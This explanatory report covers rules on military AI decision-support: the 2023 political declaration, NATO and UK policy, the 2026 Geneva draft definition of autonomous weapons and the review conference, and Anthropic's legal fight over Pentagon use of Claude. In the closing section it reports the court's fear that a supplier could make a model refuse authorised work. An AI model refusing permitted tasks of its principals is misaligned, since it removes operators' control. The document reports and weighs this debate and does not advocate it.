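Some policies cover software that only makes recommendations. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision-support systems. States that endorse it commit to training the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This describes the major's problem more directly than any weapons rule does. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how much training is enough or how to tell whether the training worked.

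The principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy also apply to AI in general. Besides governability, they include explainability and traceability, which would count against a ranking program whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The alliance has no inspectors who could order a member to withdraw such a program.

Britain has gone somewhat further in the rules for its own forces. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI, covers AI throughout the ministry and the forces, including headquarters software. Staff must follow this internal rule, but the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike couldn't easily enforce it.

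Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China, with the qualification "on use only", among 40 countries that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. A treaty limited to use would leave states free to develop the weapons. In 2018 China also proposed a very narrow definition of an autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop once it has started and that can expand its own abilities by learning. Any system with an off switch would fall outside this definition. The ride-hailing model of targeting that Gao and Chen proposed in 2025 would therefore fall outside it, even if the software assigned every strike.

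### What the experts in Geneva drafted

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting possible rules before deciding whether they would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

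The experts adopted their non-binding report by consensus in early September 2026. Its paragraph 25, which Sari analyses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), defines these systems as a combination of at least one weapon and other technical parts "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

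On an ordinary reading, this excludes the major's software, because the strike can't happen until she approves it. But Sari shows that the boundary is less clear than it looks. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Sari takes this to mean that a component counted only if the weapon couldn't work without it. A weather station that sends wind data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data.

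The chair of the talks said that the new wording means the same as the old. Sari doubts this, because parts can operate together much more loosely than the old wording suggests. In a military network, one sensor may find the target today and a different one tomorrow, with the analysis done on whichever server is free. He argues that because the text depends on what a combination is *capable* of, any sensor or program that could contribute might count as part of a weapon system. States might then have to review it under Article 36, and he is unsure whether the experts intended this.

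In the truck case, whether the draft covers the software could depend on one setting. Suppose the commander has allowed the software to call for rockets without approval if the link to the major fails. The drone, the server and the battery together can then kill without a person's intervention. Read literally, paragraph 25 would cover them even on days when the link works and the major approves every strike, because the capability is always there. If engineers removed the automatic mode, the definition would no longer cover the program, even though it would still have the same blind spot for drilling rigs. The draft therefore covers command software because of its connection to a weapon that can fire unaided, not because officers tend to accept what it recommends.

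Delegates also disputed the draft's provisions on human control. In September 2025 they were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that in the final session the United States sought flexibility in the passages on human judgment. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. She still considered it important that the document reaffirmed the need for human control, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*.

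In August, before the wording changed, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the definition in the July draft "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it. If Sari is right, the last-minute change weakened the link between a weapon and its components but may have widened the definition. A government that wants to keep its data networks out of any treaty will probably try to restore the July wording.

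### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention hold a review conference every five years. At the 2021 conference, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, and Human Rights Watch blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel. The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference did not adopt the proposal. Its president told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument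 in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Until then, the decision creates no new restrictions.

Supporters of a treaty argued that time was running out. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots said in a joint statement that armed forces were reportedly already testing and deploying these weapons. The three organisations wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate because some states had used the consensus rule to block progress for years. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that after the conference, the ICRC pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations in October.

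The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Other opponents of binding rules say that existing humanitarian law is adequate. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends part of this view. It accepts that the principle of distinction limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but argues that the principle can't justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This is a serious argument against a ban, but a weaker one against rules on testing, information and review time, since existing law leaves all three to what a commander finds feasible.

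The consensus rule lets a few governments block what most of the others want. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Treaty supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, through the General Assembly or in an independent process like the one that produced the ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would bind few of the armies with the most advanced technology.

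A binding protocol that kept the September definition would still not apply to most headquarters software. It would allow the major to approve a hundred trucks a day as targets, spending 20 seconds on each, as long as the system couldn't fire without her approval.

### Limits set by a supplier

Armies buy much of their AI from companies, and the contracts may restrict how armies use it. The American company Anthropic makes Claude, the language model that staff used with Maven during the campaign against Iran. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

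Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and that AI surveillance threatens civil liberties. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military conducts operations. Both arguments have some force. A developer usually knows better than an officer how its model fails. But voters can't remove a company's directors, and a general has to know before a battle whether the software will refuse a lawful task.

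On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

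Anthropic won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems. She also noted that Hegseth, days before calling the company a risk, had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

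On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic in the second case, upholding the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

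Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection is strong because Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, whereas a saboteur hides what the software will do.

The majority's reasoning could affect other suppliers. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Most companies that sell AI models could do the same, so a competitor that built similar limits into its product might face the same treatment.

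Anthropic's two restrictions would have done little for the oversight of recommendations even if the company had kept them both, because they concerned weapons that act without a person. In Maven, staff used Claude while people approved the strikes. The contract's restrictions covered much the same weapons as the Geneva draft and the Pentagon's own directive.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably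 rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.
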